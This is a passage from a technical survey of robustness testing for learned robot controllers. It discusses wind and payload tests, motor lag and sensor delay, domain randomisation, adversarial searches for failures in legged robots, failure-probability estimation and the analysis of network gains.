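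*GustPilot* (Habel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two controllers on a 50 g drone flying through a series of gates, with and without wind. A learned planner supplied the desired velocities, and either INDI or the drone's default PID controller carried them out. The score averages the fraction of gates passed, the fraction without a collision and the fraction of runs completed, but is zero if no run is completed. Without wind, INDI scored 98.8% and PID 88.9%. With four fans blowing across the course, INDI scored 97.2% and PID scored zero because it failed all ten runs. The results without wind gave little indication that PID would be unusable in wind.

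In another test, a person carried a fan behind the drone. The measured airspeed reached 3.5 m/s in the INDI runs but only 1.67 m/s in the PID runs. INDI completed all ten runs and PID completed six, so the unequal wind doesn't explain PID's worse result. If the two results had been close, the comparison would have been of little use. A fan on a motorised rail would have given both controllers the same disturbance.

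### How realistic the wind has to be

Natural wind contains vortices and sudden fronts that a few fans cannot reproduce. To test whether these details matter, Huang trained policies in simulation to hover in five wind conditions: still air, the smooth gusts described above, random turbulence with a standard frequency spectrum, the same turbulence with added vortices and fronts, and wind from a detailed airflow simulation. Huang then tested each policy in all five.

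The main test drone was a 0.83 kg racing model that can produce 4.17 times its weight in thrust. Its position error was 0.29–0.33 m for every combination of training and test wind conditions, but crash rates depended on the training conditions. Policies trained without wind crashed in 6–10% of runs, those trained on standard turbulence in 6–14%, and those trained on simple gusts in 0–2%.

In three of the five test conditions, the policies trained with added vortices never crashed, while those trained on gusts crashed in 2% of runs, or one in 50. These crash rates don't support Huang's conclusion that gust training ranks first in every test, but the difference is too small to show which training is better. The results do suggest that simple gusts are enough for training this drone to hover.

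The result depends on how strong the wind's force is relative to what the motors can counter. Huang estimates that an 8 m/s wind accelerates the racing drone by about 0.5 m/s² and a 27 g drone by about 8 m/s². At constant height, the racing drone can accelerate sideways at up to about 40 m/s² and the small drone, with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2.25, at up to about 20 m/s². Countering the same wind therefore uses about 1% of the racing drone's maximum sideways acceleration and about 40% of the small drone's.

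The learned policies' results fit this estimate. In 6,750 runs, the racing drone never reached its thrust limit under a learned policy. On the small drone in 8 m/s turbulence, the learned policies crashed in 36–58% of runs. A test report should give this ratio as well as the wind speed, because "stable at 8 m/s" is a much stronger result on the small drone than on the racing drone.

Results for two conventional controllers in the same study show how a test can mislead. A PID controller hovered as accurately as the learned policies in still air and never crashed there, but it crashed every time in wind. Huang attributes the crashes to its gains, which were taken from the 27 g drone. A geometric controller tuned on the racing drone itself never crashed and was the most accurate controller in wind, so the PID result is weak evidence about conventional control in general.

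The geometric controller's RMSE was 0.29 m in still air and 0.14–0.16 m in wind, but these averages cover different parts of the flight. The still-air runs ended as soon as the drone reached the target, so the initial climb dominated the average. The windy runs continued to full length and included a long, accurate hover, which lowered the average.

Al Tasim and Sun (2026), in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, gave a policy an estimate of the wind. One network infers the wind from the drone's motion and commands, and a second adds a correction to a PD controller. Al Tasim and Sun tested it in simulation on five paths, at five wind speeds and three levels of turbulence, with three random seeds. They replayed the same wind and sensor noise for each controller, so chance differences in the weather could not affect the comparison. The corrected controller had a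 lower horizontal error than PD alone in all 225 cases. The mean RMSE at three of the wind speeds was:

| Mean wind | PD alone | Learned correction, wind estimate set to zero | Learned correction with wind estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.65 m | 0.56 m | 0.51 m |
| 8 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.84 m | 0.59 m |
| 12 m/s | 2.74 m | 1.68 m | 1.03 m |

The middle column also serves as a simple fault test. If the wind estimate dropped to zero in a 12 m/s wind, the error would rise by about 60% but stay well below that of PD alone. An estimate that froze at the wrong value could do more harm, because the policy would correct for a wind that wasn't there.

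The PD baseline has no integral term, so any steady wind leaves it with an offset. By the study's drag figures, a 12 m/s wind pushes the 2.59 kg drone with 3.4 N, which moves it 26 cm from its target in hover. A baseline with an integral term might close part of the gap.

Al Tasim and Sun trained the policy in winds of 3–12 m/s and report that its performance degraded gracefully at 13–15 m/s, where PD alone failed. These speeds are for 10 m above the ground, and the wind is stronger at the drone's altitude. In one published example, 6 m/s near the ground became 9.6 m/s. At that ratio, the strongest training wind becomes 19.2 m/s, and the test winds would all exceed 20 m/s, where the simulator caps the mean wind. The drone may therefore have been tested in winds only slightly stronger than those in training.

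### Loads, damaged parts and pushes

A load changes a robot's mass and usually shifts its center of mass. If a drone's controller assumes a mass of 1 kg, has no integral term, and again uses a Kp of 10 s⁻², adding 150 g makes the drone sag by 0.15 × 9.81/10 ≈ 15 cm. A policy with memory can learn to compensate for the added weight. When Eschmann and colleagues rested a tool on a drone flown by RAPTOR, the drone adapted without a lasting loss of height.

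They also hung water bottles from their x500 drone. It could still hover with a 1.2 kg payload, which brought its total weight to 2.4 kg, and it could follow trajectories with a 0.6 kg payload. Even the heavier load may lie within the training range. If the published thrust-to-weight ratio of 3.2 refers to the unloaded drone, doubling the weight lowers the ratio to 1.6, and training included ratios as low as 1.5.

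Swapping propellers took the policy further from its training, in which all four motors of a drone always had the same thrust curve. Eschmann and colleagues replaced one, two and then three of the two-blade propellers with three-blade ones, and the drone still followed trajectories. These tests show that the recoveries are possible, but they include no success rates or tracking errors, so they can't be used to compare RAPTOR with another controller.

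Han and colleagues report more of the numbers needed for a comparison. Their controller, PACE, runs on an 11.6 kg four-legged robot. PACE estimates the torque its model does not account for, subtracts that torque from the motor commands, and passes the estimate to the policy. They compared PACE in simulation with a standard policy and with HIMLOCO, a policy that infers changes from the robot's response. The robot walked at 1 m/s under various loads, with weakened motors, and with a sideways push of 80 N for 0.48 seconds.

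| Test | Standard policy | HIMLOCO | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity RMSE, 5 kg load | 0.40 m/s | 0.19 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Velocity RMSE, 11 kg load | 0.48 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| Velocity RMSE, all motors at 80% strength | 0.35 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Recovery time after the push | 204 ms | 300 ms | 72 ms |

HIMLOCO had about half the standard policy's error under lasting changes, such as a heavy load or weak motors, but took longer to recover from the push. A good result with a heavy load is therefore weak evidence that a controller will recover quickly from a push. Han and colleagues don't report errors for the unaltered robot, so readers can't tell how much of each error the load or the weak motors caused.

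The push delivered 80 × 0.48 = 38 newton-seconds, enough to accelerate a free 11.6 kg body to 3.3 m/s, but the published recovery times are for a push in one direction at one moment. How well a walking robot resists a push depends on which feet are on the ground, so a fuller test would repeat the push from both sides and at several points in the stride.

Han and colleagues increased the load on the physical robot until it could no longer complete its walk. It carried 7.5 kg with the standard policy, failing at 8 kg, and 11.5 kg with PACE. The load added in training was at most 3 kg. Walking off a platform of known height is a convenient way to give a legged robot a repeatable impact, and they also tested the robot on platforms from 8 to 16 cm high, in 2 cm increments, with five attempts at each height. The standard policy succeeded four times at 8 cm and never at 10 cm or above. PACE succeeded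 every time up to 16 cm, and all the controllers failed at greater heights.

### Slow motors, delays and sensor errors

Real motors take time to change speed. A common model of this lag is

dΩ/dt = (Ω_cmd − Ω)/τ

where Ω is the motor's speed, Ω_cmd the commanded speed and τ the time constant. After τ seconds, the motor has completed 63% of the change.

Kunapuli and colleagues trained one policy in a simulator without motor lag or motor limits and another with both, and then tested both policies with the more realistic motors. They did the same with a conventional geometric controller. The position RMSE in the test was:

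| Motors used for training or tuning | Learned | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.856 m | 0.234 m |
| Realistic | 0.164 m | 0.183 m |

Training with ideal motors made the learned controller's error five times as large, while the geometric controller's error grew much less. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the policy trained with ideal motors had learned to switch rapidly between extreme commands, which real motors cannot follow. A simulator without lag does not penalize this switching, so a low error there does not reveal the problem.

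Delay causes a similar problem. Suppose a controller corrects an error at rate k but sees the error T seconds late:

de/dt = −k·e(t − T)

If a controller reduces the error at a rate of k times its size, but each correction arrives after a delay T, the error oscillates with growing size once k·T exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. A controller with k = 10 per second tolerates a delay of up to 157 ms, while one with k = 50 tolerates only 31 ms. Fast correction therefore lowers the tracking error in a simulator without delay, but reduces the delay that the real robot can tolerate. Engineers can't read k off a large network, so they have to find this limit by adding delay in steps until the robot starts to oscillate.

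RAPTOR's policy appears to be sensitive to delayed velocity measurements. Some of the drones it flew slowly bobbed up and down, and these drones received their velocity measurements directly from the motion-capture system. Eschmann and colleagues suspected a communication delay, and reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity by 10–30 ms. The network appears to estimate the strength of a drone's motors from how the velocity changes after each command, so late measurements distort the estimate. The same policy had coped with mismatched propellers and a hard blow, and they conclude that delays and other firmware details matter more than inaccurate masses or motor strengths. Such delays are common. O'Connell and colleagues measured 15–30 ms of computing and communication delay in their own system.

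A sensor bias can cause only a small, steady error. If a drone's tilt measurement is off by 1°, the drone accelerates sideways at 9.81 × tan 1° = 0.17 m/s² when the controller tries to hold it level. Under a PD controller with a proportional gain Kp of 10 s⁻², the drone settles 1.7 cm from its target.

Noise is a particular risk for controllers that adapt. Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues (2026), in *BoBDeLaN*, study a robot arm that infers an unknown payload from its recent positions, velocities and torques. Noise in those measurements can look like a change of payload. They point out that a network that predicts the training data accurately may still not ignore such noise.

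In one test, researchers add a single-frequency sine wave to one torque measurement in recorded robot data, run the network on the original and altered recordings, and compare the results. Repeating this at different frequencies shows which vibrations the network responds to as if they were a payload. The test is safe and repeatable because the robot doesn't move, but it cannot show how the resulting commands would change the robot's motion and therefore later measurements.

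Schulze and colleagues reduce the controller's sensitivity to measurement noise by filtering the measurements and limiting how strongly the network can respond to them, but filtering also slows adaptation. Two simple filters in series, each with a cut-off of 1 Hz, delay slow changes by about 0.3 seconds. A noise test should therefore be paired with a test in which the arm suddenly picks up a load, to measure how quickly the controller adapts.

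### What domain randomisation covers

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for variations that the simulator can represent and that lie within the chosen ranges. Kunapuli and colleagues tested it by training a learned controller and tuning a geometric one on a simulated quadrotor whose mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio varied by up to 20%, then testing both on the same variations. On a scale with a maximum of 15, the learned controller's average score was 0.6 points lower than with the unaltered drone, and the geometric controller's was 1.3 points lower. The position errors barely changed, at about 0.12 m for the learned controller and 0.16 m for the geometric one.

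With the variations widened to 40% in training but kept at 20% in the test, the learned controller's error stayed low, at 0.113 m, while the geometric controller's rose to 0.216 m. The geometric controller has to use the same eight gains for every drone, so their values are a compromise.

The equations the policy trained on still describe a heavier drone, with one number changed. Even a policy trained without randomisation had an error of only 0.124 m on the altered drones. Motor lag adds an effect that those equations leave out, which may explain why the learned controller did far worse in the motor-lag test.

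RAPTOR's training also doesn't cover changes during a run. The simulator draws a drone's properties at the start of each run and then keeps them fixed. A delivery drone that releases its package in flight changes mass within a fraction of a second. RAPTOR may well cope with this, since it adapted to the tool, but the engineer has to test the release itself as well as flights with and without the package.

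Even within the chosen ranges, some combinations are very rare. Han and colleagues randomised eight quantities, including the load, motor strength and friction. If the simulator draws each one independently and evenly from its range, the chance that those three are all in their worst tenth is 1 in 1,000, or about four of the 4,096 simulated robots. The chance that all eight are is 1 in 100 million. Random tests drawn from the same ranges would miss such combinations too, which is one reason to use optimisation to search for bad cases.

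Wide randomisation can also make a policy cautious. Eschmann and colleagues explain that a policy without memory cannot distinguish a weak drone from a strong one, so its commands must be safe for both. A policy with memory can identify which drone it is flying, but this takes a moment. Engineers should therefore test such a policy immediately after switching it on. Eschmann and colleagues did this by activating RAPTOR on a drone already moving at 4.5 m/s, and it brought the drone to a hover.

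A controller can work outside the ranges it was trained on. PACE carried almost four times the largest load in its training, and RAPTOR flew with propellers that were not in its training. A reviewer still needs to know where each test lies relative to those ranges. In Han and colleagues' tests, motors at 80% strength are at the edge of the training range, while the 5, 8 and 11 kg loads are well beyond it. Success with the weakened motors therefore shows that training achieved its purpose, while the load results are evidence of generalisation, though only to changes in load.

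## Searching for failures that random tests miss

Some failures occur only under a particular sequence of disturbances, which fixed or random pushes rarely produce. If the 1 kg drone with a position gain of 10 s⁻² has a damping ratio of only 0.1, it sways for several seconds after a push. A steady sideways force of 1 N moves it 17 cm on the first swing and 10 cm once it settles. If the force changes direction at random every second, the typical displacement after ten seconds is about 25 cm. If the force reverses every second in time with the sway, the drone ends up 61 cm from its target. With a damping ratio of 0.7, no timing of a 1 N force can move it more than 11 cm. Both versions of the drone could track a path equally well in still air.

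Falsification uses an optimiser to look for such sequences. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating how probable any failure is. For falsification, any disturbance sequence that makes the robot fail will do, but engineers learn most from the mildest one, because it shows how much margin the controller has. The problem is then to find the smallest b for which some sequence d₁, d₂, …, d_T makes the robot fail, subject to

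|dₜ| ≤ b and |dₜ − dₜ₋₁| ≤ r

where b limits the size of the disturbance and r limits its change per time step. For controller C, whose correction stops at an error of 5 cm, b is just above 10 cm per second, the strongest steady push that the controller can hold at that error. A large network offers no such shortcut, so the optimiser has to try sequences in simulation.

### Setting up the search

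In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a version of this search for four-legged robots. They froze the walking controller and trained a second network, the adversary, to choose disturbances 50 times a second based on the robot's current state. The controller follows velocity commands, so its tracking error is the difference between commanded and actual velocity.

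The first step is to set limits, because a 10,000 N push would topple any 50 kg robot and teach the engineer nothing. For their main test, Shi and colleagues used these:

| Disturbance | Limit | Largest change per 0.02 s |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways velocity command | ±0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Turning command | ±0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s |
| Error in measured roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° | 0.3° |
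| Force on the feet | ±15 N | 1.5 N |

Motion-capture measurements support the 3° limit. They showed that the robot's orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost 3°, even while it walked on a flat indoor floor. The limits on how fast the adversary's output can change matter because an unrestricted adversary tends to switch between extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues also penalised large weights in the adversary to make its output smoother.

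Other studies place similar limits on different disturbances. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026) caps the speed and acceleration of the adversary's wind, then adds standard turbulence. Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, searched for satellite-positioning errors that a drone's consistency checks would not flag. In simulation, these errors cut a navigation policy's mission success from about 98% to 28–29%.

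The next step is to choose the adversary's reward. Shi and colleagues penalize their adversary by one point for every step on which the robot stays up. They add small bonuses for tilting the body, shaking it and driving the motors past their torque limits, to guide the search before it finds its first fall.

A simpler choice would be to give the adversary the negative of the controller's reward. When Shi and colleagues tried this, the adversary never toppled the robot. Most of the controller's reward is for accurate and efficient walking, so the adversary scored better by keeping the robot walking badly than by ending the run with a fall. For the same reason, a search that simply maximises tracking error may find sloppy motion and miss crashes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) nevertheless uses the negative of the controller's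 reward on a simulated four-legged robot, to avoid hand-designed terms.

### Standard push tests and human testers

Shi and colleagues began with a simple policy that walked at 0.4 m/s on flat ground in simulation. A learned adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. They compared the adversary with four standard tests using the same forces: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions on the same schedule, and random impacts lasting 0.2 seconds. None of these tests produced a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the robot fell every time under the adversary.

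A thousand trials without a fall are good evidence that the robot rarely falls under pushes drawn in the same way, but they reveal little about how it handles well-timed pushes. The comparison between random and adversarial pushes is somewhat uneven, because the adversary could change its push 50 times a second. Random pushes that changed equally fast would have been a useful control.

Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot, using joysticks to push it and to change its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, taking between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds. For this comparison, the adversary could change its output only five times a second and received no joint measurements, but it still toppled the robot after 1.4 seconds on average. The contest shows that a few minutes of manual testing is a weak test, even when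 the tester knows robotics. More volunteers might have succeeded with more time, since the adversary had trained for far longer than five minutes.

### A field-proven policy and a 3° error

The second target was a much stronger policy that rarely failed in the field. It runs on ANYmal, a four-legged robot made by ANYbotics. The winning team had used it in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest in underground environments run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

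In simulation, orientation errors within 3° combined with changing velocity commands made the robot fall on flat ground. Shi and colleagues then repeated the attack on the physical robot, using only false orientation readings and changing velocity commands. They left out the forces on the feet because they could not reproduce them accurately on hardware. The robot lost its balance again, and an early stop ended the run before the robot hit the ground. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2°, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in reality.

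Within the limits in the table, the adversary failed to topple the robot using commands, orientation errors or forces alone, but succeeded with every combination of two. This policy would therefore have passed a test plan that introduces one kind of disturbance at a time. On simulated stairs, the adversary also used the terrain, first turning the robot towards an edge and then toppling it.

Conventional controllers can have such weaknesses too. With the same limits on commands and orientation errors, the method toppled a simulated Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, that was using model predictive control.

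### More robust, with the same tracking error

Shi and colleagues then continued training the stronger policy, with a 5% chance that the learned adversary would replace the usual random disturbances. They kept the share low because frequent attacks can make a policy overcautious. A new search found no attack that toppled the robot under the retrained policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The physical robot also withstood the new attacks while an operator disturbed it further.

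Its ordinary performance barely changed:

| Terrain | Change in average velocity error | Change in average joint torque |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.002 m/s | +0.42 N·m |
| Rough | −0.006 m/s | −1.76 N·m |
| Standard stairs | +0.008 m/s | +0.26 N·m |
| Random stones | +0.006 m/s | −0.26 N·m |

The retrained policy tracked its commands slightly worse on three of the four terrains. A reviewer who compared the two policies by tracking error would have rated them equal or chosen the original, even though a 3° sensor error could help make the original fall. The average tracking error probably doesn't reveal this weakness because the robot rarely enters states where the two policies behave differently during ordinary walking.

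*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with the Unitree G1 humanoid. The study compared a policy trained with random disturbances to one trained against a learned adversary, with the same limits on both kinds of disturbance.

| Training | Success under random disturbances | Success under learned attacks | Velocity error, undisturbed |
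|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% | 0.206 m/s |
| Learned adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.195 m/s |

The policies differ by 3 percentage points on the random test and by almost 96 under the learned attacks, while their velocity errors differ by about 5%. On the physical robot, with 20 attempts per terrain, adversarial training raised the success rate from 45% to 85% on stairs and from 55% to 90% on slopes. On grass the rate rose from 80% to 95%, but that is a difference of three successes and could be chance.

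Tracking error sometimes falls as robustness improves. In the same study, adversarial training lowered every tracking error the researchers measured on whole-body motions. When the physical robot followed a 48-second dance, it accumulated error and lost its balance after 26 seconds under the policy trained with random disturbances, but it finished the dance under the adversarially trained policy. A long, demanding reference motion can therefore reveal a weakness that doesn't appear in ordinary walking.

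One round of retraining may not be enough. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained a simple policy with pushes mainly from the front and back. The first search found that pushes to the left toppled it. After they retrained it on those pushes, a second search found that it was still vulnerable to pushes to the right. It became more resistant on both sides only after a second round of retraining. Each retrained controller needs a newly trained adversary, because the old one mostly tests the fault that the engineer has just fixed.

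### What later searches changed

Zhang, Cao and colleagues penalized the adversary for each time step it disturbed, so it concentrated its attacks on vulnerable moments, such as the step from flat ground onto stairs. Retraining against this adversary also worked better than retraining against one that attacked all the time, which made policies cautious. Without disturbances, those cautious policies performed worse than the policy trained with random disturbances.

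An adversary often settles on one way of toppling the robot, but changing the weights in its reward can produce other failures. Shi and colleagues did this and also found sequences that made ANYmal hit its own front leg or overload a knee motor. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) builds variety into the search. Its method describes each terrain with 64 numbers, sorts the terrains by the mix of problems they cause, such as stumbling, hard footfalls or drifting off course, and keeps the most difficult terrain for each mix.

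In about eight hours on two consumer graphics cards, the search produced 930 terrains for a simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot. One of them revealed that the controller always veered to one side on platforms of a particular width, which hand-made test terrains could easily have missed. The researchers then retrained the controller in three ways, for the same number of episodes, and compared the success rates:

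| Test terrains | Retrained on hand-made terrains | Retrained on half hand-made, half difficult random | Retrained on half hand-made, half found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Difficult random | 92.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Found by the search, not used in training | 74.3% | 87.6% | 95.7% |

The three controllers performed about equally well on the hand-made terrains. The most important result is on difficult random terrains, where the controller retrained on terrains found by the search did at least as well as the one that had practised on difficult random terrains. It therefore learned more than how to cross the kind of terrain the search produces. But the method does not check that a robot could physically cross each terrain, so some of the remaining failures may be due to impassable terrain rather than the controller.

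In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues at ANYbotics (2026) used a network that predicts danger, instead of an adversary, to choose training conditions. The network estimates future tilting, leg folding and unwanted leg contacts, and training returns more often to the terrains and random events with the highest predicted risk. On a simulated ANYmal on difficult terrain, this lowered the failure rate to 4.8%, from 6.2% with the strongest alternative training schedule. On the physical robot, lower-leg collisions fell by 63% across three matched pairs of training runs.

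For a controller that follows recorded motions, engineers can also search for motions that make it fail. The humanoid tracker in *OneSteer* (2026) generates its plans from random noise, so it can produce different plans for the same motion. The researchers ranked 7,884 motion clips by how much these plans disagreed, which required no simulation. The tracker failed on 91% of the top 2% of clips, compared with 6.8% of the whole collection. But the top 2% is only about 158 clips, so roughly three quarters of the 537 failing clips ranked lower. The method is a quick way to find examples to repair, but a motion that ranks low may still fail.

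*MADR* (2025) computes worst-case wind forces and torques for a simulated quadrotor flying fast towards a pillar. Its controller stayed safe in 98.9% of 100,000 runs, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS, an earlier method. The gain was much smaller in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), where adversarial training increased the average time a pushed biped stayed upright from 8.5 to 9.7 seconds.

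### Is the failure likely enough to matter?

The disturbances that falsification finds may almost never occur, but even a rare sequence can matter to a large fleet. If a sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any minute of a robot's operation, 1,000 robots working eight hours a day will encounter it about once every two days. If the chance is one in a trillion, the same fleet will encounter it about once in 5,700 years, and repairing the fault may not be worth any loss of performance.

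Importance sampling can estimate which case applies. The engineer draws N disturbance sequences from a distribution q that makes failures common, then weights each failure by how likely its sequence is in real use, p, relative to q:

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) · Σ p(Xᵢ)/q(Xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail

If 400 of 1,000 runs fail, and each failing sequence is 100,000 times more likely under q than in use, the estimated failure probability is 0.4/100,000, or 4 in a million. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adapts q to the system's state at each moment. On four test systems, this gave more accurate estimates than ordinary random sampling or earlier forms of importance sampling.

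The estimate is too low if the search misses a common kind of failure. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the cross-entropy method, a widely used search, produced too many unlikely failures and missed whole groups of common ones. The engineer also has to know p, how likely different conditions are in operation. Shi and colleagues measured orientation errors of almost 3° but did not measure how often such errors coincide with the wrong sequence of commands. They call the risk non-negligible but don't quantify it.

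### Is the failure real, and what if the search finds none?

A simulated fall may result from a flaw in the simulator. Replaying the sequence in different software is an easy first check. *Booster Lab* (2026) runs each humanoid policy in two further simulators before using it on hardware, and *AGILE* (2026) replays identical scripted commands in two simulators. Hardware gives stronger evidence. Shi and colleagues' hardware results matched their simulations at both 2° and 3°, in tests of one policy on flat ground, without pushes.

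A search cannot find a failure that the simulator cannot produce. RAPTOR's bobbing came from delayed velocity measurements, so an adversary in a simulator without that delay would have missed it. Engineers can also let the adversary alter the simulator. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), the adversary chooses errors in the aerodynamic model. Over 1,000 simulated trials, the learned controller's average path error was 2.29 m with random model errors and 2.77 m with adversarial ones, and its average peak error rose from 6.50 to 8.02 m. The adversary can still choose only from the kinds of error that engineers include.

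A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the controller may be robust or the search may be weak. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness. One way to check a search is to run it on a controller with a known fault. If the search misses that fault, its failure to find others is little evidence that a controller is robust. Shi and colleagues' policy trained mainly on pushes from the front and back served as such a test. They knew it was vulnerable to pushes from the sides, and the search found this weakness.

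Engineers should also restart the search from different random settings, reward different kinds of failure, and spread some tests evenly across the operating range. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends evenly spread tests as a fallback when the most difficult cases reveal no failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines a targeted search over starting states with a statistical bound on the probability of failure. Showing that no disturbance sequence within the limits causes a failure requires a mathematical proof, but a search that finds no failures is still useful evidence if the report states the disturbances allowed, their limits, the number of restarts and which planted faults the search found.

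## Inspecting the network and proving stability

A disturbance that makes the robot fail may exist even if a search finds none. If the controller is a short formula, an engineer can often use algebra to determine whether one does. With controller A from the three-controller example, the error follows de/dt = (1 − k)·e, with a gain k of 3. The error keeps shrinking as long as the gain stays above 1, and the feedback can arrive up to 0.43 seconds late before the error starts to oscillate with growing size. These allowances are the controller's gain margin and delay margin. A trained network has margins too, but nobody can determine them just by looking at its weights.

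### What opacity costs

Without a readable control law, an engineer also has no reason to assume that the controller behaves smoothly between tested states. At an error of 4 cm, controller A corrects at 12 cm per second against an outward drift of 4 cm per second, which leaves a surplus of 8 cm per second. Suppose the engineer knows that the correction changes by at most 10 cm per second for each centimetre of error. The drift changes by 1 cm per second for each centimetre, so the surplus changes by at most 11. Half a centimetre from the tested state, the surplus is still at least 8 − 5.5 = 2.5 cm per second, so tests 1 cm apart cover the gap between them. Without such a limit, each test covers only the state tested. Controller C, for example, recovers from an error of 4.9 cm but diverges from 5.1 cm.

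Software can always compute an upper limit on the slope of a ReLU network, but the limit may be too high to be useful. For the three-unit toy controller with slopes of 10, 10 and 30, adding the slopes gives 50, but the true maximum is 40 because the first two units are never active at the same time. In deeper networks, multiplying the limits of successive layers also multiplies their overestimates.

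Engineers can reasonably disagree about whether they need to know what is inside the controller. One position is that closed-loop testing is enough, because users care about what the robot does, and a flight includes the real motors, firmware and delays, which the weights do not describe. Most of the evidence for RAPTOR comes from closed-loop tests. Eschmann and colleagues also flew it outdoors at ground speeds of up to 10 m/s, in wind of about 7 m/s with gusts of up to 10 m/s, and saw no sign of instability.

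The opposing view is that tests must be combined with some knowledge of how the controller works. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, argue that safety-critical uses need guarantees that testing alone cannot provide. The simulated legged robot supports their argument, because it passed every standard push test but always fell against a learned adversary.

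The disagreement is about how much a test in one state implies about neighbouring states. Engineers can test a machine with one moving axis and three possible loads so densely that the question hardly matters. They can't do that for a drone with twelve state variables, so they need some limit on what happens between the tested states. This knowledge can be partial, like the limit of 10 in the example. It also doesn't replace flight tests, because studying RAPTOR's weights would not have revealed the delayed velocity signal that made it bob.

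### Reading local gains

Even a large network has an exact gain table at any single state where it is differentiable. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, sets out the calculation. The engineer runs the network on one input and records the slope of every unit's activation function at that point. For each layer, these slopes multiply the rows of the weight table W, giving a table J of local sensitivities. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the whole network is the product of the layers' tables:

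K = J_L · … · J₂ · J₁

Each entry of K is the change in one command per unit change in one measurement. Standard machine-learning software computes K automatically.

The next step is to combine K with the plant. If small deviations x of the plant follow dx/dt = A·x + B·u, then setting u = K·x gives

dx/dt = (A + B·K)·x

Small deviations decay if every eigenvalue of the matrix A + B·K has a negative real part, and the size of that part gives the rate of decay. For a controller that updates in discrete steps, every eigenvalue must instead have a magnitude below 1.

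For one horizontal axis of a hovering drone, differentiating the network might give an acceleration of −10 m/s² per metre of position error and −0.63 m/s² per m/s of velocity error. The eigenvalues are then −0.32 ± 3.1i, so the drone sways about once every two seconds and takes roughly three seconds to lose 63% of the swing. With −4.4 in place of −0.63, the eigenvalues are −2.2 ± 2.3i, and the same decay takes less than half a second. The first drone is the lightly damped one that a well-timed force of 1 N moved by 61 cm. The two drones can have the same tracking error in still air, but comparing their eigenvalues distinguishes them before take-off.

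A policy with memory needs a larger table, because its memory is part of the closed loop. RAPTOR carries 16 numbers from one step to the next. Adding the drone's 12 state variables, 4 motor speeds and 4 previous commands gives 36 variables.

Controller C shows why one operating point is not enough. On the reference, its gain is 3 and its eigenvalue is 1 − 3 = −2, exactly as for A. The engineer has to repeat the calculation at larger errors, and has to look at the command itself as well as its gain:

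| Controller and error | Local gain | Eigenvalue | Correction | Drift | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C at 4 cm | 3 | −2 | 12 cm/s | 4 cm/s | Shrinks |
| C at 6 cm | 0 | +1 | 0 | 6 cm/s | Grows |
| A with correction capped at 15 cm/s, at 6 cm | 0 | +1 | 15 cm/s | 6 cm/s | Shrinks |

The last two rows have the same gain and eigenvalue but opposite outcomes. Away from the reference, an eigenvalue describes whether two neighbouring runs move apart, not whether either returns to the path. A local gain of zero is therefore a reason to investigate further, and the correction in the fourth column determines the outcome.

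Moon's own examples contain at most six hidden units and no plant, so they only illustrate the method. They do show that saturated units respond less to changes in the input and that different units then dominate the output, which is the effect that matters for C.

A grid of operating points can miss a narrow bad region, but for small ReLU networks, software can list every region. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does this by crossing from each region into its neighbours. It found 734 regions in 4.6 seconds for a policy with eight inputs and two layers of 64 units, trained to land a simulated spacecraft. It took just under 16 minutes to find 6,370,164 regions for an aerospace policy with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units. An engineer could then check the gains in every region. A humanoid tracker with 785 inputs is far too large for this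 method.

Finding a stable eigenvalue in every region would not prove that the robot is stable, even if the list of regions were complete. A robot that would settle if it stayed in either of two regions can still gain energy each time it crosses between them.

### Linear probes

Gains describe how a policy responds, and probes test what information it holds. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted after training, that predicts some quantity from a network's internal numbers h:

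estimate = w·h + b

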